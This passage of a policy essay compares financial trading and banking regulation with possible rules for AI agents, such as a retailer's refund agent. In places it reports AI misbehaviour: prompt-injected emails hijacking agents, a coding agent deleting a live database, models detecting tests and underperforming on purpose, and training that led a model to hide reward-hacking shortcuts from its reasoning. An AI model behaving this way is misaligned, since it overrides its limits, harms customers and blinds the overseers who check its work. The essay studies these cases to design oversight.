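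More exact wording about the final block would have been more useful, because such a block limits the loss whatever the cause. If the rule had expressly required an automatic cutoff between the router and the exchange, Knight's reviewers would have struggled to accept a monitoring screen as enough. The EU's throttle would probably have stopped Power Peg too, if Knight had put the counter outside the faulty code and set a sensible limit on repetitions.

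A mistake at Citigroup's London trading arm on May 2, 2022, shows how much depends on that number. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, describes a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" blocks that the trader could override without reading them all. Citigroup had a "hard" limit on each stock, which no trader could override, but had set it at $2 billion. Its New York desk had a hard limit on an order's total value, but London did not. The trader noticed the mistake and canceled the order after about 15 minutes, by which time the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

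British rules already required "appropriate" limits, and the PRA fined Citigroup for breaching that requirement as well as broader principles. A rule could require a hard limit on total value, but a regulator would struggle to choose one figure for every trading desk. The regulator could instead require each firm to justify its figure using past orders and test it with deliberately mistaken ones.

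The two accidents don't show how often such controls work, because an order that a computer rejects rarely leads to a public investigation. Even at Citigroup, the controls stopped $255 billion of the mistaken order, according to the Financial Conduct Authority.

### Regulation AT and the principles that replaced it

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, considered going further than the SEC. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required the trading firm, its broker and the exchange each to check orders. Certain automated trading firms would also have had to register with the CFTC and give it their source code on request, without a subpoena. A revised version in November 2016 reduced the three levels of checks to two and changed the source-code provisions.

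The CFTC voted three to two to withdraw its proposed Regulation AT (*Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020). Many commenters had called the proposals too prescriptive, likely to duplicate existing controls, and not worth their cost. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that Regulation AT would have "frozen in time" a list of controls from 2015, although futures trading had since grown by more than half.

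However, firms also strongly opposed having to register and give access to their source code, and neither requirement has much to do with how detailed a rule on order limits should be. There was also disagreement about whether Regulation AT was prescriptive or principles-based. Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawing it, pointed out that the CFTC had originally described it as principles-based, and that some public-interest groups had found it too principles-based.

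The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), consists of three short requirements for exchanges. An exchange must have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, apply its own controls to every electronic order, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The rules and controls must be "reasonably designed", so an exchange does not break the first two principles merely because a disruption occurs. Those two are closer to broadly worded management-based rules than to outcome-based ones. The SEC's rule, by contrast, applies to brokers, as Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* (2020) notes.

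Tarbert defended the principles by arguing that exchanges understand their own systems better than the government does and have good reason to keep their markets working. CFTC staff are also in constant contact with the exchanges and can examine what they do. Critics, including the advocacy group Better Markets, replied that the interests of exchanges differ from the public's and that the principles were too imprecise to enforce. The CFTC answered that it had enforced similar principles against the Options Clearing Corporation in 2019.

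Behnam objected mainly that the principles required nothing new. The CFTC itself believed that exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of the risks, so Behnam asked whether it was doing more than creating "a box that will automatically be checked". At the same time, the vague wording gave the CFTC a "blank check" to demand more later. Behnam also thought the agency had ignored its best evidence. On April 20, 2020, the price of an American oil futures contract fell by more than $39 in 20 minutes and settled below zero. The fall triggered automatic controls of the type discussed in Regulation AT, but the CFTC withdrew that proposal before its staff had studied how well the controls worked.

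Commissioner Dan Berkovitz also opposed the withdrawal, and asked why exchanges needed another broad principle when a regulation already required them to control the risk of disruptions. But he supported the final principles, partly because they made clear that the CFTC would judge what was reasonable by an objective standard. They passed four to one in December 2020.

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether the principles have reduced disruptions. An evaluation would be difficult because the principles would have changed little if exchanges already had the controls. An episode from before the vote supports both sides. In the fall of 2019, the data generated by trading in one interest-rate future reportedly increased tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat violators, which suggests that exchanges can respond without detailed federal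 rules. But Behnam argued that required message limits could have prevented the surge.

Europe kept its detailed standard, but the detail has not made supervision uniform. In February the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued guidance on subjects where national supervisors' practices had diverged, including order controls and testing. The standard does not mention AI. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in the annual self-assessment. The guidance is not binding, but it suggests that a management-based clause can cover a new technology without being amended.

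### What carries over to the retailer's agent

The retailer could apply almost the same limits on money to its refund agent. The payment software could reject any refund above a set amount, and any refund that takes the day's total over a daily limit. The daily limit would catch many small mistaken refunds. After an unusual number of refunds, a throttle could disable the payment tool until an employee turned it back on.

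As with brokers, it matters who controls the limit. A customer's email with hidden commands might persuade the agent to ignore a cap that is written only in its instructions, but the email cannot change a cap set by the card issuer. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) warns that attackers may plant material in the information that an agent's controls rely on, so a cap based only on the payment amount is safer than a check that reads the customer's explanation.

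Limits on access also transfer from trading to AI agents. The American rule allows only people and accounts approved by the broker to use trading systems, and the retailer could likewise give its agent only the credentials it needs. Such a limit would have helped the software company whose coding agent deleted its live database, but a limit on payment size would not have.

Early experiments with AI trading agents support the use of hard limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports a simulation with 400 agents in which such limits, combined with a fast-acting control, eliminated the crashes the agents caused. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) had two of Anthropic's Claude models trade in a simulated market. One task required an agent to offer to both buy and sell the same share, so it risked trading with itself. Without controls, Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself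 in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30, and software that rejected self-trading orders reduced it to none.

The controls also reduced Sonnet's useful trading by about 15 percent, mostly because of a separate limit on how many prices it could quote. The absence of violations proved little, since the software blocked exactly the orders that would have triggered the alarm. Similarly, if the retailer's payment system blocked unapproved refunds above $500, its records would contain none, however badly the agent behaved in other ways.

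*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) objects that trading rules refer to decisions by "persons" or "firms", so it is unclear how they apply to autonomous agents. This is a minor problem for order limits. A broker must reject an oversized order whether a person or a program produced it, and the EU holds a firm fully responsible for trading software it buys.

The analogy is much weaker for actions other than payments. An order to buy shares has a price and a quantity, and a computer can compare each with a limit. An email promising a customer a free replacement has no such number, nor does a decision to delete a file. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that a single planted instruction can make a business agent send mass emails, delete data or misuse credentials. The retailer can cap the number of emails or forbid deletion, but a cap of 100 emails a day still permits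 one that discloses the customer database.

The stop button is also less effective for the retailer. A trading firm can cancel unfilled orders, but the retailer cannot recall a sent email or a completed payment. Requiring a stop button would still be worthwhile, since some agent products have no documented way to halt them.

The testing rules transfer least well to AI agents. Doubling the volume of messages shows whether a trading system can handle the load, but sending an agent twice as many ordinary emails would not show how it responds to a hostile one. The EU's annual simulated cyberattacks are a better precedent, but an agent's underlying model may change several times in a year. The European standard also requires a review before each material change, which works only if the firm knows a change is coming. The retailer may not know, because the developer decides when to replace the model.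 A similar rule for agents would have to require developers either to announce changes early enough for deployers to retest or to keep the old version available until they have.

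## Broad principles enforced by supervisors, tested in British finance

Nobody has measured what the CFTC's principles achieved, but British financial regulators have relied on broad principles since 1992, and a bank run occurred during that time. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks, insurers and investment firms until 2013, put eleven Principles for Business at the top of its rulebook. One required firms to treat their customers fairly, and another required them to organize their affairs responsibly, with adequate systems for managing risk. Both are broadly worded, but the first is a general duty and the second is a management-based rule. The label "principles-based" therefore described the FSA's wording and covered more than one kind of rule.

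### How supervisors give a principle its content

The law professor Julia Black explains how such principles work in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008). A broker could avoid an exact deadline for small orders by combining them into one large order, much as the retailer's agent might split a refund to stay under $500. A duty to treat customers fairly covers such tricks, but only if the broker and the regulator agree on what is fair.

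Firms and regulators agree on what a principle means mainly by talking. The firm works out how the principle applies to its own business, and a supervisor who continuously monitors the firm questions its reasoning. The regulator and trade associations also publish guidance. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) formally "confirmed" some of the industry's guidance. A firm could cite its compliance with confirmed guidance as a defense, but the FSA promised not to penalize firms merely for taking a different approach.

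Complying with the fairness principle could be demanding. The FSA expanded it into six goals, one of which was that customers should face no unreasonable barriers when they complained or switched provider. Supervisors then examined how firms designed, marketed and sold products and what happened after the sale. At each stage, the firm had to show that it had put customers' interests at the center. The FSA also published examples of good and poor practice so that firms could compare themselves with others.

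Penalties also helped define what the principles required. Five Citigroup traders in London used a computer program to send sell orders to several European bond markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. At least one market had to close. No rule prohibited the strategy, because nobody had foreseen it. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million for breaching two principles and made it give up almost £10 million in profit.

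The case is a good argument for supplementing any set of exact rules for AI agents with some principles, because agents may also find harmful methods that no rule-maker has imagined. Black recommends such a mixture for regulation in general. But customers could not sue a firm for breaching one of the FSA's principles, so the principles' effect depended on the FSA's willingness to enforce them.

### From the 2007 statement to the run on Northern Rock

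In April 2007 the FSA set out its approach in *Principles-based Regulation: Focusing on the Outcomes that Matter*. Black summarizes the FSA's four reasons for relying more on principles. Detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct such as the misselling of financial products, and they adapted poorly to changing markets. Senior managers and small firms found them hard to follow. They also encouraged firms to obey the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. The FSA nevertheless planned to keep some detailed rules, and its rulebook still ran to several thousand pages a year later.

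The FSA's chief executive, John Tiner, acknowledged that the approach would require different skills. As Langton (2007) reported in *FSA sets out future of regulation*, Tiner promised to recruit and train staff who could make the necessary judgments. According to Professional Adviser's *FSA to reward good 'principles' practise*, firms the FSA considered well managed could expect lighter supervision and possibly lower capital requirements.

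Northern Rock got into trouble within months. It had become Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender by borrowing heavily for short periods from other financial institutions instead of relying on customers' deposits, according to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. That funding dried up in August 2007. Northern Rock asked the Bank of England for help, depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalized the lender in February 2008.

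About eighteen months before the run on Northern Rock, an FSA panel put the bank under the regulator's lightest form of supervision and extended the interval between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. Internal auditors later examined how the FSA had supervised the bank from January 2005 to August 2007, and the FSA published a summary of their findings in March 2008. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reports that the supervisors had paid too little attention to the bank's business model as market conditions worsened. There were too few supervisors, nobody kept records of some key meetings, and senior FSA managers were not involved enough.

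### Whether the principles or the supervisors failed

The audit suggests supervisors failed to apply the principles. One of the eleven principles required firms to maintain adequate financial resources, so the wording did not prevent FSA staff from challenging how Northern Rock funded itself. The FSA's board approved a program to improve supervision but reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. Parliament's Treasury Committee, which found a "substantial failure of regulation", criticized how the FSA had operated its system for concentrating on the riskiest firms.

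International comparisons also make it hard to blame the principles alone. The *Turner Review*, a wider study of the crisis that the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, published in 2009, compared Britain with the United States, Spain and Canada. The United States and Spain supervised banks intensively and relied more on rules, whereas Britain and Canada used fewer supervisors. One American regulator kept more than 30 staff on site at a bank of Citibank's size, and they checked procedures down to individual loan files. Even after hiring 280 more people, the FSA expected to have only 10 to 20 working on a major bank, none of them permanently on site. Yet American supervisors had been no better at preventing bank failures, while Spain and Canada had both come through the crisis relatively well.

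Four countries are too few to settle the matter, and the comparison doesn't vindicate principles either. Turner thought more specific requirements might explain the two successes. Spain made its banks build up reserves against future loan losses in good years. Canada limited how much banks could borrow relative to their capital, and required insurance on any mortgage with a deposit below 20 percent. Some detailed rules elsewhere did badly, including those that let large banks calculate their capital needs with their own models. Black (2010) writes in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles but that detailed rules "did not fare much better".

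The evidence also counts against the FSA's approach itself, because the light supervision was partly deliberate. The 2007 statement had offered it as a reward for good internal controls. Supervisors concentrated on whether a firm had sound systems and processes, and left its business strategy largely to the directors. A bank with well-documented controls could therefore be relying on borrowing that might disappear within weeks. The Turner Review distinguished the poor supervision of Northern Rock from this general approach, and called for both better execution and "a different philosophy of regulation".

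Tiner's successor, Hector Sants, went further in March 2009. Professional Adviser's *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation* quotes Sants as saying the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Supervisors would rely less on managers' reports and more on branch visits and "mystery shopping", in which an official poses as a customer. They would also step in before a firm's plans caused harm. Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009) reports that Sants called this a move from observable facts to "judgments about the future".

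The FSA produced both the audit and the Turner Review, so it was judging itself. Sants said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have saved the bank, as Langton (2008) reported in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*. The Treasury and the Bank of England were also unprepared. According to *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, a report by the NAO, Britain's public spending watchdog, they and the FSA had identified in 2004 gaps in their ability to handle a failing bank, but did not make closing them a priority.

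On balance, the evidence counts more against the FSA's supervision than against its broadly worded principles, but the two are not fully separable. A regulator that replaces rules with judgment needs more people able and willing to exercise that judgment, and the FSA had presented its principles partly as a reason to leave well-run firms alone.

### Black's seven paradoxes

Black's 2008 article, written while the crisis was still unfolding, describes seven paradoxes, or ways principles can defeat their own purpose. Some of its evidence is anecdotal, and Black thinks detailed rules would not necessarily avoid the same problems. The paradoxes are still a useful list of what could go wrong.

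Officials may give a general principle a very specific meaning without writing it down, which Black calls the interpretive paradox. For example, the rules of London's junior stock market did not specify what share of a company its owners had to offer to the public, but in practice the exchange expected at least 10 percent. Regular participants knew this, but a newcomer could not have learned it from the rules.

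Regulators can try to solve this by explaining themselves, but too much explanation creates a communicative paradox. The FSA discussed fair treatment in so many speeches, policy papers and other documents that firms worried they had missed something. Compliance staff and lawyers studied every speech by an official for hints of a change.

The compliance paradox is that firms may not use the freedom a principle gives them. If they are unsure what the regulator will accept, they may choose the most cautious method or copy one another. Consultants sold many firms broadly similar systems for proving that they treated customers fairly. If a government starts with principles for AI agents and plans to add exact rules later, consultants might similarly set the rules in practice before the government does.

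Firms may ignore a principle if the regulator never penalizes anyone for breaking it, but if the regulator punishes every honest misjudgment, they will demand exact rules to protect themselves. They may also complain that the regulator is changing the rules retrospectively. British regulators faced this objection when they ordered firms to review personal pensions that the industry had missold for years while regulators took no action. Exact rules are easier to enforce against an uncooperative firm, because an inspector can point to the required size of a fire door instead of debating what a safe workplace needs.

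Two more paradoxes arise inside the firm. Principles require compliance staff to make more judgments, which can strengthen a good department but overwhelm a weak one. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC, 30 percent of financial institutions said their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant obstacle. The ethical paradox is that principles should encourage managers to ask what is right, but uncertainty can lead them to calculate what they can get away with. Consultants advised financial firms to weigh the cost of complying against the risk of not complying. A manager at the retailer might similarly consider how likely a regulator is to notice the agent's refund refusals, rather than whether they are fair.

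Black considers the last paradox, about trust, the most important. Principles work when firms discuss problems openly and regulators respond predictably. Working together under principles can build trust, but the system can't function unless some trust already exists.

### The Consumer Duty

The FSA's successor for consumer protection, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), returned to broad wording with its Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarizes the duty as requiring firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, tell consumers what they need to know, and help them work towards their financial goals.

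The FCA combines this general duty with management-based requirements. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), firms must also monitor what happens to their customers and fix problems. This monitoring addresses one weakness of the FSA's earlier approach, because a firm cannot show that it complies just by describing its procedures. The approach still depends on the firm choosing its measures honestly and on the FCA checking them.

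There seems to be no independent evaluation of whether the Duty has reduced harm. Such an evaluation would be difficult because the Duty covers most of retail finance, leaving few similar firms outside it for comparison. In January 2026 the FCA launched the Mills Review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance. Ropes & Gray's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* notes that the FCA used the review to ask whether the Duty remained fit for purpose. By July the FCA was calling for tougher AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026).

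### What British regulators expect of agents

*Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which the FCA published on November 24, sets out expectations for agents that rely mainly on duties firms already had. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they built it or bought it. Albu reports that they must be able to show they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress.

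Firms must also prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank has to work out how to recognize an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and who would be liable if it did. In separate advice to consumers, the FCA describes several ways of delegating authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits. The expectations for firms are mostly questions to answer, whereas the trading rules in the United States and Europe list controls to install.

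A technology company may come under the FCA's authority without intending to. Some services require authorization whatever the provider calls itself, and an agent can gain new functions after launch. For example, if the retailer's agent began arranging loans for customers who wanted to pay for a refrigerator in installments, the retailer might need permission to act as a credit broker.

For ordinary refunds, the retailer answers mainly to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA tells businesses to test an agent before deploying it and to make sure it respects customers' statutory rights. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) adds that a business should regularly review its agent's exchanges with customers to check that refund decisions reflect what the customers asked for. The CMA can act on a breach without a new law on agents because a 2024 consumer protection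 law gave it direct enforcement powers, as Knights' *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI in consumer-facing businesses* explains.

The Information Commission, which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, may also take an interest in the same agent. All four regulators belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the forum gave the example of a retail assistant that could raise concerns for every member at once.

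On October 30 the four published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents. They hold that the law still applies when an agent acts autonomously, so a deployer cannot use that autonomy to reduce its responsibility.

However, several firms may share that responsibility. Data protection law distinguishes a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, from a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. SCL's *When AI Acts* reports that the Information Commission's predecessor found these roles hard to assign when different organizations supply an agent's model, software, tools and data. The retailer is probably the controller of its order records, but it may not know what its suppliers do with the customer emails that pass through their systems. The Information Commission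 has called for evidence to inform a statutory code, which would carry more legal weight than guidance.

Firms have complained before that they cannot tell what principles require. The Financial Services Practitioner Panel's *The Practitioner Panel welcomes FSA paper on Principles-based regulation* refers to a 2006 survey in which the industry asked the FSA to say more clearly what it expected. Parliament's Treasury Committee raised a broader concern about AI in January 2026, when it said it was not confident that the financial system was ready for a major AI-related incident, as Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services* reported.

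The regulators have responded largely with more guidance and discussion. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), which it updated on December 1. It promises regular updates on a separate page about agents, offers to help firms test their products, and plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with companies and policymakers. This should help a bank with a large compliance department, but a small deployer may find it as hard to follow as the FSA's speeches, especially with three other regulators also publishing advice.

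The trust that Black considers essential is also incomplete. In November the four regulators wrote to ministers about firms launching personal agents in Britain, complaining that the firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). If developers tell regulators about an agent only shortly before its release, they have little time to agree on what a principle requires of it.

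Regulators will also struggle to find enough supervisors. The FSA assigned too few people to Northern Rock, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, and an ordinary retailer has no supervisor. According to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*, the FCA plans to automate more of its supervisory work and intervene sooner. Automation might reveal unusual patterns across thousands of firms, but someone would still have to challenge the managers, which Northern Rock's supervisors did not do rigorously. Regulators could more realistically hold continuous conversations of this kind with the few developers whose models run most agents than with every business that uses an agent.

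## Rules on outcomes: numerical targets and liability for harm

Close supervision takes more staff than most regulators have. A regulator could instead judge a firm only by its results, through a performance standard or a general duty. A performance standard is useful only if somebody can measure the result honestly, and a general duty does little to deter a firm that could never pay for the harm it caused.

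### How many clean tests a target needs

Suppose an inspector rechecks 300 of the retailer's refund decisions and finds none wrong. The agent may still make mistakes, because a sample can miss rare ones. If the agent gets a fraction *p* of its decisions wrong, and the decisions are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives, very nearly,

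highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ number of clean trials

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The inspector can therefore be 95 percent confident that the retailer's error rate is below 3 in 300, or 1 percent, which would just meet a limit of 1 wrong refund in 100. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same calculation when a side effect has not appeared in any trial.

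Testing for rare harms takes a very large number of trials. Showing that hidden commands hijack the agent less than once in a million emails, for example, takes about 3 million trials without a hijacking. At 1,000 emails a day, the retailer would need more than eight years to collect them, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. Each replacement restarts the count unless someone shows that the new model is at least as safe as the old one.

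Such a demanding test also fails good agents. An agent that fails once in 2 million emails does so half as often as the standard allows, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3 million emails without a failure. The law could instead make the regulator prove a breach, but then bad agents would pass. In a test of 10,000 emails, an agent that failed ten times as often as the standard allows would show no failures about 90 percent of the time.

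Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to the tests that AI companies publish. A model that refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a well-known public test, could still comply with up to 0.57 percent of similar requests. If the true compliance rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, refusing all 520 favors the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If it is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the factor is only 1.3, so the test barely distinguishes the two. Kaur examined eight collections of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

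Skilled attackers can produce stronger evidence than a long list of prompts. In Kaur's example, a team of testers can break into 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of safe ones. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A tester would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to learn as much about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests. The percentages are invented, and a regulator would need to know the real ones. A team that breaks into nearly every model, safe or unsafe, provides little information despite its high success rate.

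The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three million copies of the same polite email amount to one trial, and dishonest customers will write something new once they learn what the tests contain. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical guarantees for agents that perform multi-step tasks, and warns that these guarantees rest on assumptions that audits do not test. Someone must also be looking for the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The retailer's records might show no leaked addresses because nobody reads the agent's outgoing mail.

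Numerical targets therefore suit harms that happen often enough to measure, such as wrong refunds or Salmonella on raw chicken, though it still matters who measures them.

### When banks measured their own risk

Banking shows what can happen when regulated firms supply the measurements. A bank's capital is the money, mostly from shareholders and past profits, that can absorb its losses. The Basel agreements, which set international standards for banks, require a bank to hold capital equal to at least a set fraction of its loans, with riskier loans counting for more. The requirement resembles a performance standard because the bank must reach a measured ratio but can choose its own borrowers.

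The first Basel agreement sorted loans into a few broad classes and set one capital requirement for each, so a bank could earn more by making the riskiest loans in a class without needing more capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this by letting banks estimate each borrower's chance of default with their own models. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement, so banks had a reason to estimate low.

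Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, measured the effect using data on 1,603 German banks. Of these, 45 banks, with about half of all the loans, applied to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over several years. Banks still had to estimate default risks for portfolios awaiting approval, but those estimates did not affect their capital requirements.

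The delay created a natural experiment. A company might borrow from two of these banks, one with approval for the relevant portfolio and one still waiting for it. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they determined how much capital the bank needed, enough to reduce the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

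The low estimates were also wrong. For loans under approved models, banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8 percent, but the actual rate between 2008 and 2012 ranged from 2.1 to 3.0 percent a year. Predictions for the other loans were about right or slightly too pessimistic. Banks charged more interest on the loans they had rated as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

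Supervisors had examined every model before approving it, and banks had to have used each one internally for at least three years. The approved models were better than the others at telling which borrowers would default, but they underestimated the overall risk. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and found that banks did not cut their estimates for existing loans when supervisors approved their models. The bias was worse in loans made after the reform, and also at banks that were short of capital and so had more to gain. Other explanations are possible, and the study does not weigh the lost safety against benefits such as extra lending.

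Basel III, the next agreement, kept the models but limited how much a bank can gain from them. Under a floor agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted loans and other assets cannot be less than 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard formula. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50 percent in January 2025. It is scheduled to rise to 55 percent in 2026, which would not yet affect this bank, and to reach the full level in 2030. Britain postponed its version until January 2027.

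A similar backstop could work for AI agents. A regulator could let the retailer report its own refund error rate but recheck a random sample, and use the figure from that sample if the two differed widely. The sample would be cruder than the retailer's full records, but the retailer could not influence it. Hiring an outside auditor would help less if the auditor depended on the retailer for future work.

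### Volkswagen and models that recognize tests

Volkswagen cheated more directly than the banks. American law limited the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car could emit, and the official test took place on rollers in a laboratory. Software in Volkswagen's cars detected the test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the Environmental Protection Agency found emissions of up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

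An AI model can behave differently under test even if no one programmed it to. Tests often look artificial. For example, a test's fictional company may have an implausible name or only twelve people in its customer database. A model may learn to recognize such signs, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Developers now check for this. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) includes a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

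More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could produce 3 million clean results as easily as 300. The equivalent of driving the car on the road is to sample the agent's real work afterward, since the agent could not have known which decisions an inspector would choose. This is easy for refunds but does not work for a hijacking that happens once in ten years, which a regulator can observe only by staging it. Test recognition is therefore most damaging for the rare harms that already need the most testing.

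Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might alter a test so that its faulty program passes. But if training also rewards or penalizes the reasoning, a model may learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on a training run that put this kind of pressure on the reasoning. Language about shortcuts fell by 61 percent, so anyone reading the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before,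 which is good evidence that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning some of them. However, this was one small run, and Google did not use it to produce a released model.

Regulators should therefore set targets for what an agent does, such as the payments it makes, and not for what it writes about its intentions. A limit on suspicious statements in an agent's reasoning would encourage developers to train agents not to make them. The regulator would then lose a useful source of warnings while the conduct continued.

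### When the harm is bigger than the firm

A general duty needs no target or test because the firm decides how much care to take. If the retailer expects its agent's mistakes to cost it $60,000 a year in compensation, it will spend $20,000 on a check that prevents half of them.

Some general duties apply before anyone is hurt. The American workplace-safety law that the National Academies use as an example covers recognized hazards that are "likely to cause death or serious physical harm". An inspector can therefore penalize an employer for an unguarded machine that has not yet injured a worker. The National Academies' other example, liability for oil spills, makes the operator pay after a spill.

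Liability deters a firm only if the people harmed can find out who was responsible and are willing to make a claim. Few customers will sue over a missing $40. A regulator or a group lawsuit can combine many small claims into one large one, but neither can make a firm pay more than it has.

Consider a company with $100 million of assets whose agent has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, perhaps by disabling hospital computers across a country. The expected harm is

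0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million a year

But the company cannot lose more than everything it has, so its own expected loss is

0.1% × $100 million = $100,000 a year

Now suppose a safeguard costing $1 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so it is well worth having. But it would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $50,000, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. Doubling the damages would not help, because the company could not pay even the original amount.

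The company's managers are also unlikely to learn from experience. They have a 99 percent chance of going ten years without the disaster, and may conclude that the safeguard was unnecessary. If the disaster happens, the victims will recover at most one cent for each dollar they lost.

Managers also care about their reputations, their jobs and other people, so they would be less careless than the calculation implies. The problem is also smaller for very large companies. A developer with $50 billion of assets could pay the whole $10 billion, so it has a financial reason to buy the safeguard. This is one argument for holding large developers liable for catastrophes caused by small deployers.

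### Whether the developer or the deployer should pay

It is still unclear which of them the law would hold liable. Consumer regulators in Britain and the United States look first to the business that uses the agent, but private lawsuits raise questions that the regulators' guidance does not settle. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question of who must compensate consumers "wide open".

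This uncertainty matters more now because the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether existing American law covers rogue agents. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds the gaps especially serious for model developers. Members of Congress are drafting bills. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, describes one from Senator Mark Warner that would set up a federal framework for consumer agents.

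A California law in force since January bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). The law does not specify how to divide liability between the developer and the deployer.

The main argument for holding developers liable is that only they can find and repair many faults. An article in Lawfare makes this point about AI systems that are too complex and opaque for anyone else to examine. Research ICT Africa's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* adds that it is fairer for developers to be responsible for technology they profit from than for users to bear the costs.

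But deployers make choices too. Lawfare gives the example of a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and uses it anyway. Holding only the developer liable would make little sense, because the doctor might be more careful if he or she could also be held liable. The same goes for a retailer that ignores a warning not to connect its agent to a payment card with no spending limit.

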